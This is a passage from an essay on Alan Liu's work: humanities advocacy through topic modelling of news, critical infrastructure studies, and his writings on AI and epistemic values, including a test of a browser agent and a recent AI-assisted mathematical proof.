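The finding about "hard" also counts against a strong version of Liu's argument. Heuser and Le-Khac needed concepts to make sense of the finding, but no theory had led them to expect it.

### What do the newspapers say?

Liu began acting on his criticism before he made it in public. In November 2010 he, Geoffrey Rockwell and Melissa Terras founded 4Humanities, which uses digital methods to argue for the humanities. Two discussions on an academic mailing list had prompted them, one about whether the field was becoming too industrial and the other about British budget cuts. Liu wrote in the mission statement that digital humanists "woke up" to their responsibility to help. He opens the 2012 chapter by confessing that this was a lie, because they hadn't yet woken up. He imagined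 software that would make advocacy part of ordinary research, for example by also producing a poster or short video from every scholarly article.

Advocates first needed to know what the public was hearing about the humanities, so in 2013 4Humanities started a project called WhatEvery1Says to collect public statements about them and find better arguments than the well-worn ones. The Mellon Foundation gave it $1.1 million, and teams at UCSB, California State University, Northridge, and the University of Miami did the main work from October 2017 to 2021. Liu and colleagues report in *What Everyone Says* (2022) that they gathered 1,028,629 English-language documents, mostly journalism published after 2000, that contained "humanities" or, for some purposes, related terms such as "liberal arts" and "science". For comparison, they took a random sample of 1.38 million documents from the same sources.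 They also collected about six million posts from Twitter and Reddit.

Nobody can read a million articles, so the team relied mainly on topic models, which are statistical models that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. If some articles often contain "London", "Parliament" and "minister", and others "London", "bank" and "shares", the model can separate the two topics without any information about Britain. It can also put "London" in both. A person then reads the lists of words and names them "government" and "finance".

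The model represents each topic as a set of probabilities for words, and each document as a mixture of topics. If an article is 70% finance and 30% government, and "London" makes up 2% of the words in the finance topic and 1% in the government topic, the model predicts that "London" will make up 1.7% of the article's words (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 1%). The computer adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the words in the documents. Researchers can then use the results to find the articles with the largest share of a topic and read those closely.

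The team found that journalists rarely mention the humanities. In a sample from leading American newspapers, 2% of articles mentioned them and 7% mentioned the sciences. The "crisis of the humanities" that preoccupies professors hardly appeared outside student newspapers. The word "humanities" often turned up in notices of lectures and festivals, and in wedding announcements and obituaries, where a family might mention a degree or an award. Journalists writing about science described discoveries, such as planets and genes, while a typical humanities story announced that a professor would give a talk. Even writers who defended the humanities were vague about them, claiming, for example, that history majors do "everything".

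The most appealing result concerns obituaries, where *What Everyone Says* reports that mentions of the sciences and the humanities are nearly equal in number. It also reports that documents mentioning the sciences outnumber those mentioning the humanities by about 25 to 1, but that figure comes from a different collection. In the newspaper sample that supplied the obituaries, the overall ratio is only 7 to 2, so the contrast is real but much smaller than the 25 to 1 figure suggests. The team also warns that it did not adjust for how many people with each kind of education had died.

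A larger problem with searching for "humanities" is that it misses stories about the humanities that don't use the word. A reporter who writes about a newly discovered letter by Benjamin Franklin will probably call it history, so the story is left out of the corpus unless it also mentions "humanities", while the announcement of a lecture at a humanities center is included. The researchers knew that their search would miss a great deal, and chose the word partly because it catches general discussion as well as particular fields. But this choice may partly explain their finding that the humanities seem to have no content, so it is safer to treat that as a finding about the word.

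As the WhatEvery1Says (WE1S) team explains, topic models treat a text as a "bag of words" and ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "the dean defended the professor" from "the professor defended the dean". The team also noted that its models tended to hide political differences, and opponents in a quarrel do often use the same words. The historian Benjamin Schmidt had cautioned in *Words Alone* that humanists too readily assume a topic is coherent and keeps the same meaning across a whole corpus. The WE1S team read sample articles and ran surveys and focus groups on two campuses, which helps with this problem. It published its results on one-page "cards" with links to the evidence, so other people can check how topics were named as well as the arithmetic.

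The team recommended that humanists stop talking about their own crisis and join work on larger ones, such as climate and disease, which also involve history, language and ethics. This recommendation is based less on the word counts than on views Liu already held, since he had said much the same in 2012. The counts do support the more modest advice to tell people what humanists have found.

Liu has since helped to found the Center for Humanities Communication, which takes science communication as its model and is meant to provide training, resources and tools for explaining why a country needs the humanities alongside the basic sciences. In his response to being named Faculty Research Lecturer (2025), he says that the public has perhaps never been more sceptical of research expertise.

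### Critique and repair

WhatEvery1Says helped humanists make their case, but it only partly answered Liu's 2011 question about power. His fuller answer is critical infrastructure studies, the study of technical and institutional systems, from roads to databases, as carriers of culture and power. He was already working towards it in *Drafts for Against the Cultural Singularity* (2016), where he looked for a method for a time after the great age of theory and cultural criticism.

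Critical infrastructure studies draws on several fields, including the history of large technical systems and research on media, cities and the environment. In *Critical Infrastructure Studies and Digital Humanities* (2026), Liu and his co-editors Urszula Pawlicka-Deger and James Smithies give most weight to the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. In 1999 Star observed that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks, and that what counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it. Most people climb stairs without thinking about them, but stairs are a barrier to somebody in a wheelchair. The editors conclude from these observations that a system can be broken for some people because it works for others. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a city fits its benches with bars so that homeless people can't sleep on them.

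Liu and his colleagues want critics to use this approach to build and repair things as well as criticize them. The French sociologist Bruno Latour had complained that critique is like a hammer, good for knocking down walls but useless for repairs. Liu and his colleagues concede that digital humanists once looked naive beside scholars of new media, who attacked Facebook and Google. But they argue that those scholars were commenting from a distance, while digital humanists could change the systems they used. Their best example is Mukurtu, software for sharing cultural heritage that two scholars developed with the Warumungu, an Indigenous community in Australia. Most archives either open a photograph to everybody or lock it. Mukurtu lets a community decide that only its members may see it, for instance, or only women. The software addresses the sort of question about privacy that Liu had raised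 in 2013.

Liu (2020) applies the same thinking to diversity in "Toward a Diversity Stack", which grew out of a 2018 talk, *Digital Humanities Diversity as Technical Problem*. Digital humanists liked to call their field a "big tent" with room for everyone. Liu prefers a "stack", after the internet's layers of protocols, each of which relies on the one below. The bottom layers of his stack are methods for handling, in order, many languages, many media, and corpora that don't represent the population. The next layers are the ways scholars divide identities by place and period, and the top layer is the theory of identity.

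Suppose a scholar wants to study how immigrants to California described their lives. If the software can't read Chinese type, the study loses the Chinese newspapers at the lowest level, and no theory can restore them. If it handles only text, the study also loses photographs and songs. The newspapers that remain may come mostly from San Francisco. Then the scholar has to decide whether a writer from Canton in 1880 belongs under China, California or both, and what "identity" means for such a person. The WhatEvery1Says project had run into this kind of problem. Its team found little coverage of how women and people of color relate to the humanities, but could not be sure of this result because the commercial news databases it used had gaps.

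The image works less well in the other direction. A web browser works regardless of the type of cable, whereas a theory of identity affects which languages people bother to digitise. Liu's layers are more entangled than the internet's, although he is surely right that good intentions in the upper layers can't make up for missing texts.

Liu (2026) announced the free online edition of the 2026 volume in June. Its 19 chapters cover topics ranging from the electricity that big data consumes to a community wireless network in Philadelphia. The editors tried ordering the chapters with topic models and other programs, which produced some groupings they had not thought of. They kept their own arrangement because they knew the field and had read every chapter closely.

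Some critics doubt that people who depend on technical systems can reform them from within. Wendy Chun, a media theorist, argued at a convention panel in 2013 that the "dark side" of the digital humanities was their bright side, the promise to save the humanities by giving graduates technical skills. Lisa Rhody defended the field in their published exchange, *Working the Digital Humanities* (2014). Chun's point also applies to Liu, who had promoted 4Humanities by saying that digital work catches the eye of administrators. In *The Digital in the Humanities*, an interview with the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, David Golumbia borrowed Martha Nell Smith's description of the field as a "refuge" from messy political issues. He saw no reason why English professors who teach film and television in the ordinary way should treat the digital differently. In the title of their contribution to a later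 volume of the series that published Liu's chapter, Seth Long and James Baker called the union of digital and critical work "elusive."

Mukurtu shows that scholars can build a system on different principles from a commercial one, but it is harder to show that such a system affects anyone outside the universities and museums that adopt it. Liu and colleagues reply that universities teach hundreds of millions of students, and that values such as openness and rigor are social as well as scholarly. But Liu had said in 2013 that what students learn from humanists mostly stays confined to private life. He hoped technical training would be the exception, but an employer can easily hire a graduate for the technical skills and ignore the criticism taught with them.

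Some contributors to the volume are doubtful too. Matthew Hannah and Miriam Posner want digital humanists to see information workers as a labouring class and to move resources from the top to the bottom, which would take more than better software. Maya Dodd and Sharika Parmar write about India, where the internet is mostly in English and the gap may widen because companies train AI language models almost entirely on English. They suggest this problem is too big for the digital humanities to deal with from inside the university.

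## What does Liu say about AI?

Liu first wrote about ChatGPT on 3 December 2022, three days after its release, in eight short posts on the social network Mastodon. He reprinted them the next day in *Theses on Large Language Models and 'Good' Writing* (Liu, 2022). In the first thesis, he argues that society will soon have to decide which valued qualities of writing it can hand over to language models, so that people can be "recognized, rewarded, and held responsible" for the others. Like the questions in *The Laws of Cool*, this one is about work and credit, and Liu can ask it without deciding whether a machine thinks.

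### Good writing

Liu (2023) addressed *What is Good Writing in the Age of ChatGPT?* to UCSB's graduating English majors that June. He began with Plato's story of an Egyptian king who distrusts the invention of writing because pupils who rely on it will stop using their memories and only seem wise. People say similar things about ChatGPT. But once societies learned to trust written documents, writing gave them things memory could not, such as exact copies, and changed what they wanted from memory.

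Liu expected AI to find its place in a similar way. It would write standard business and administrative prose, and people would be rewarded for less predictable qualities, such as creativity, ethics and "speaking truth to power". Expecting rewards for the last of these is optimistic, since the people with power are usually the ones who pay. He also told the graduates that AI would compete for entry-level writing jobs like his own first job, writing obituaries as a newspaper intern.

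Liu was thinking about machine learning before ChatGPT. In a 2020 keynote, *Humans in the Loop*, he asked how people learn from the results that algorithms extract from immense datasets, and whether the humanities' methods of interpretation could help. In *Messages and values in the age of machine learning* (2023), he discusses an old essay on postcards by the Polish theorist Stanisław Pietraszko, who held that culture is neither communication nor information. A filter that gives somebody the face of a cat seems to fit this view, because it is nearly all culture and conveys no information. But social media companies use machine learning to work out which posts hold people's attention, then promote those posts and sell advertising around them, so the joke becomes an input to the system. Liu argues that nobody can see into such a system well enough to separate its function from its values or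 biases.

In *Data Science and the Post-Liberal Arts University* (2025), Liu asks what universities should teach. He looks at American data science degrees, which combine a core of shared methods with "domains" where students apply them. He compares these degrees to the liberal arts, which also spread students across many disciplines, and sees them as a sign that universities are moving towards applied knowledge. He wants students to learn both how to apply knowledge and what applying it has meant, including that liberal education was for the "free man" and excluded people who worked with their skills. This curriculum builds on his 2013 answer to Stephen Ramsay that technical training should carry more than skills.

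### Trying out an agent

In October 2025 Liu asked Fellou, a web browser with built-in AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks), to collect 100 definitions of the humanities, with citations, for the Center for Humanities Communication (Liu 2025, *Humanities Definitions Research Project*). He chose a task that people do badly. Definitions appear in journals, government documents and the press, and he admitted that on his own he would have picked whatever looked interesting.

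Fellou drew up a plan of 17 steps and searched many sources at once. The structure of the search impressed Liu, but the handling of sources did not. Fellou mixed quotations with close paraphrases and didn't reliably mark which was which, even after Liu changed the prompt to ask for this. It credited a university's humanities center with a definition that the center had taken from a federal law. Fourteen entries came from one essay by the scholar Geoffrey Galt Harpham, and Fellou cited Wikipedia nine times in the summary of its own findings. Liu says the results he inspected were always accurate in essence, but the exact words are often essential to a literary scholar.

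Liu considered the spreadsheet useful raw material, partly because its entries were much shorter than what humanists usually write about themselves. In *agentic AI for research?* (2025), he told colleagues on a mailing list that agents could be very useful for sprawling subjects, and asked whether anyone disagreed. Another scholar, in *Brief Notes* (2025), adapted Liu's prompt to a project on the literary canon but declined to give a new company's browser any passwords. Liu had a related worry, and wanted to put files and websites off limits before an agent started work.

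Agents have improved a lot since then, but Liu still has trouble finding out where their answers come from. In October 2026 he asked current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to predict the state of the humanities in 2056. He thought only Claude Opus 5.5 produced something interesting, an interactive diagram, and he wanted to know how to make a version from sources people could check.

### The words for good knowledge

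*AI Virtue* (Liu, 2026), Liu's longest piece on AI, turns from good writing to good knowledge. He gave a lecture on it in February as UCSB's Faculty Research Lecturer, released the article in July, and will publish it in *Modern Fiction Studies* in 2027.

Liu thinks people judge AI at one scale at a time. The poet Meghan O'Rourke, writing in *The New York Times* about students and chatbots, extends her own hard-won pleasure in writing to a whole generation. A paper on breast cancer in developing countries moves abruptly between overworked doctors and the design of a diagnostic system. Liu says these writers take for granted familiar units like the user, the tool and the hospital. But people already run teams of AI agents in which one directs the others, and a company with one or two human employees can use them to simulate a whole organisation. The present grouping of user, AI and training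 data may become as obsolete as the grouping of driver, horse and wagon.

Liu looks for a common vocabulary in epistemic values, the qualities people praise in knowledge or a knower. Philosophers often separate the virtues of a knower, such as open-mindedness, from the values of knowledge itself, such as accuracy. Liu uses one term for both because words like "rigorous" and "creative" fit either. These words also describe what jobs require. An editor should be accurate, objective and thorough, and someone who is also ethical and brave might make an investigative journalist. Calling a machine accurate therefore suggests something about whose work it could do.

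In the 2023 speech, Liu listed "predictive" among the rationalist virtues, along with "objective" and "reproducible". By 2026 he was calling the word a trickster, like the coyote in Native American myth, because it could belong with either "generative" or "predictable". A language model writes by predicting what comes next, and readers disagree about whether the result is generative or predictable.

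To see which values scholars apply to AI, Liu collected 553 articles published in English in 2024 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. The index Web of Science listed 227 of them as highly cited, and the other 326 came from arts and humanities journals. He searched for the second group separately because, in February 2025, the highly cited list included no articles from those journals. He made a topic model of each set, and 22 topics worked best for both. The highly cited articles were mostly about health care, business, education and policy, while the arts and humanities set had topics on the teaching of writing, philosophy, music and religion.

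His simplest comparison is of word frequency. "Creative" makes up 0.144% of the words in the arts set, or 11 to 12 uses in an article of 8,000 words. In the highly cited set, "creative" and "creativity" each make up between 0.050% and 0.063%, or four to five uses. "Innovation" is more common in the highly cited set, at 0.246%, than in the arts set, at 0.079%. In the arts set, "creative" and "creativity" together are about twice as common as "innovation" and "innovative". In the highly cited set, "innovation" and "innovative" are about two and a half times as common as the other pair.

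Liu says he expected this, since "innovation" is the usual business word for creativity. The count contains some noise because many journals print Creative Commons licences, which also forced him to leave "commons" out of a related list. But one licence notice per article would inflate the smaller figure proportionally more, so removing the notices would probably make the difference between the sets look bigger.

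### From "generative" to "capable"

Liu next uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Suppose a program counts how often three words occur near "cup" and near "court", and gets (6, 1) for "tea", (8, 1) for "coffee" and (0, 7) for "lawyer". On a graph, lines from the origin to "tea" and "coffee" point in almost the same direction, and the line to "lawyer" is nearly at right angles to them. Programs often measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lines, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Here it is 0.999 for "tea" and "coffee" and 0.12 for "coffee" and "lawyer". Real embeddings cover many thousands of words and condense the information into shorter lists. Liu took one called GloVe, which its makers had already trained on other texts, and adjusted it to his articles.

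Liu starts with a word he already regards as a value, looks up its nearest neighbours, and then looks up theirs. The method resembles Heuser and Le-Khac's use of seed words to study novels. Because he starts from a value, he doesn't pretend to approach the data without ideas. From "responsibly" he gets to "honestly" and then, to his mild surprise, to "creatively". But all three are adverbs that could follow "use AI", and embeddings group words by grammar as well as by meaning.

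Liu draws his main conclusion from a trail that leads from "generative" to "capable" and "ability". He offers two readings of it. Creativity and capability may be different ideals, since creativity suggests genius and being capable just means doing the job. Or creativity may itself be turning into everyday capability, as it began to do when companies called some employees "creatives". Liu develops the second reading into generativity, a possible successor to creativity and an ideal of capability that workers and AI could share. He suggests that people might in future speak of "generatives", or find a more elegant word.

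The embedding gives this very little support. Articles about generative AI often discuss what it is capable of, which would bring "creative" and "capable" together whatever anyone thought about creativity. Some of the closeness may also come from the older texts used to train GloVe. A corpus from a single year cannot show a change, so a better test would compare articles from, say, 2014 and 2024. If "creative" had moved closer to "capable" in that time, the ideal might be changing.

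Liu acknowledges most of these limits. He downloaded and prepared the articles by hand, so he covered only one year, and he left out preprints, where AI researchers often publish first. He describes his groupings of values, such as "playful" with "fun" and "humorous", as hypothetical, and wants linguists and experts in other fields to improve on them. He has put his models and word lists online in a kit for anyone to use.

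Liu's best argument for generativity doesn't depend on the embedding. At the end of the article, he confesses that *The Laws of Cool* was partly an act of mourning for students who would spend their lives in cubicles writing code and reports, or now prompts. He asks why creativity shouldn't become an ideal that includes them. This is generous, but managers might also like an ideal that makes everyone capable, because it would make workers easier to replace. If the ideal includes machines too, people may have to share their jobs with them. Liu expects "hard definitional and ideological battles" over the idea.

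He also wants critics to be less predictable in both praise and blame. Some of the scholars he cites defend AI's hallucinations, its confident false statements, as a kind of storytelling that helps people make sense of things when information is missing. Others think readers may come to enjoy "slop", or poor AI-generated material, as they came to enjoy kitsch. Liu is sympathetic, and compares slop to the endless lists in Rabelais. He was less sympathetic when Fellou presented its own wording as quotation, because he needed to know what the sources said.

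### Boden and the Riemann hypothesis

Liu relies on the philosopher Margaret Boden to describe what might be left to humans. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinatory creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a known territory, like a driver who turns off onto a smaller road. Transformative creativity is like building a new road, and lets people think what they "couldn't have thought before".

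In 2023 Liu predicted that AI would take over combinatory creativity and that people would explore in partnership with it. He expected transformative creativity to remain a human talent, at least until artificial general intelligence arrived, if it ever did. By 2026 he expected AI agents to explore more and more by themselves, but he still thought the highest rewards would "presumably" go to transformatively creative people.

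In November 2026, four months after Liu released the article, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that he had found the proof with Claude. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

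This is much more than combining familiar ideas, but it is harder to say whether it is transformative. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that they needed a new approach, but an immense search using existing approaches could also have succeeded. A computer has checked every step of the proof, which establishes that it is correct but doesn't show whether its ideas are new. The best evidence will be how mathematicians use it. If they find a method in it that lets them ask questions they couldn't have asked before, it will be transformative in Boden's sense, but by early December they had had the proof for only two weeks.

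Boden's definition is also awkward to apply to a language model, because it depends on what somebody could have thought, given the conceptual spaces in their mind. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody knows where the edges of its conceptual space are. A sceptic could say that anything it produces must already have been inside that space, but then no achievement by an AI could ever count as transformative. So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Liu's prediction, but it does make the prediction much less comforting, because people who hope to live by the kind of creativity that AI lacks now have to hope that the proof did not require it.

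The proof also shows how much faster a field can accept AI's work when it already has norms for judging it. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics line by line, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A historian who gets a new interpretation of the French Revolution from Claude has nothing comparable. Even in mathematics, checking the proof doesn't settle how much of the credit Alpöge should get, which is the sort of question Liu has been asking since 2022.

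### Waiting for norms

Liu thinks the answers will take a long time. Before his February lecture he told UC Santa Barbara that society needs the patience to wait "at least a generational interval" for AI to become normal. He said what matters is how AI will be good and bad once it is part of ordinary life. In the article he draws on "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that effective use of AI will probably lag behind its invention by a decade or more, as happened with electricity and computers.

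More than a billion people already use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because people can take up a chatbot long before their employers reorganise work around it. Institutions are still improvising rules. Liu notes that a University of California workgroup advised in 2026 that a central framework should leave room for each discipline's own norms. In October the preprint server where he had posted *AI Virtue* limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions rose anyway, Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 ("Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap").

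However, the history of writing may be a misleading guide. People in medieval England had centuries to learn which documents to trust, and parchment changed little in that time. AI models change every few months, so by the time a university has spent a year writing rules for a tool, its students may have stopped using it. In the same article, Liu says that society will "soon" have to decide which work to hand over. It is reasonable to wait before making a final judgement of AI, but the graduates he addressed in 2023 can't wait a generation for their first jobs, and employers will decide sooner than that whether to hire them.

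Other humanists are less patient. Liu cites an essay in which Colin Milburn and Rita Raley, his colleague at UCSB, object that language models appropriate other people's work and, playing on the word, call for "inappropriate" AI policies. In a passage quoted in *untimely models*, Raley and Matthew Kirschenbaum argue that the models have "radically transformed" the basis of language in human-made signs. Scholars in the field of Lauren Goodlad, who edits the journal *Critical AI*, have emphasised the electricity and water that AI consumes. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that models make words but people make meaning, and that the cost of computing power lets corporations capture the research.

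These critics mostly ask who owns AI, who pays for it and whose work went into it. *AI Virtue* begins with similar questions, about who will get the rewards and who will do the accounting, but a study of the words in journal articles can't answer them. In 2011 Liu had told digital humanists to move from metadata to power and finance, but in this paper he stays closer to the metadata than these critics would. None of his writings on AI discusses alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, or catastrophic risk, apart from a passing reference to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

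Liu returned to the subject of power in two talks in Australia in August 2026. In one he asked how humanists should balance suspicion of AI against its promise. In the other he doubted whether critical infrastructure studies could cope with AI on its present scale. Scholars can work with small open models, but they may learn little from them about the systems most people use. Otherwise they depend on the companies they want to criticise. No English department can build a frontier model or publish its code, whereas Liu built Voice of the Shuttle mostly by himself and helped to publish the code of *Agrippa*.
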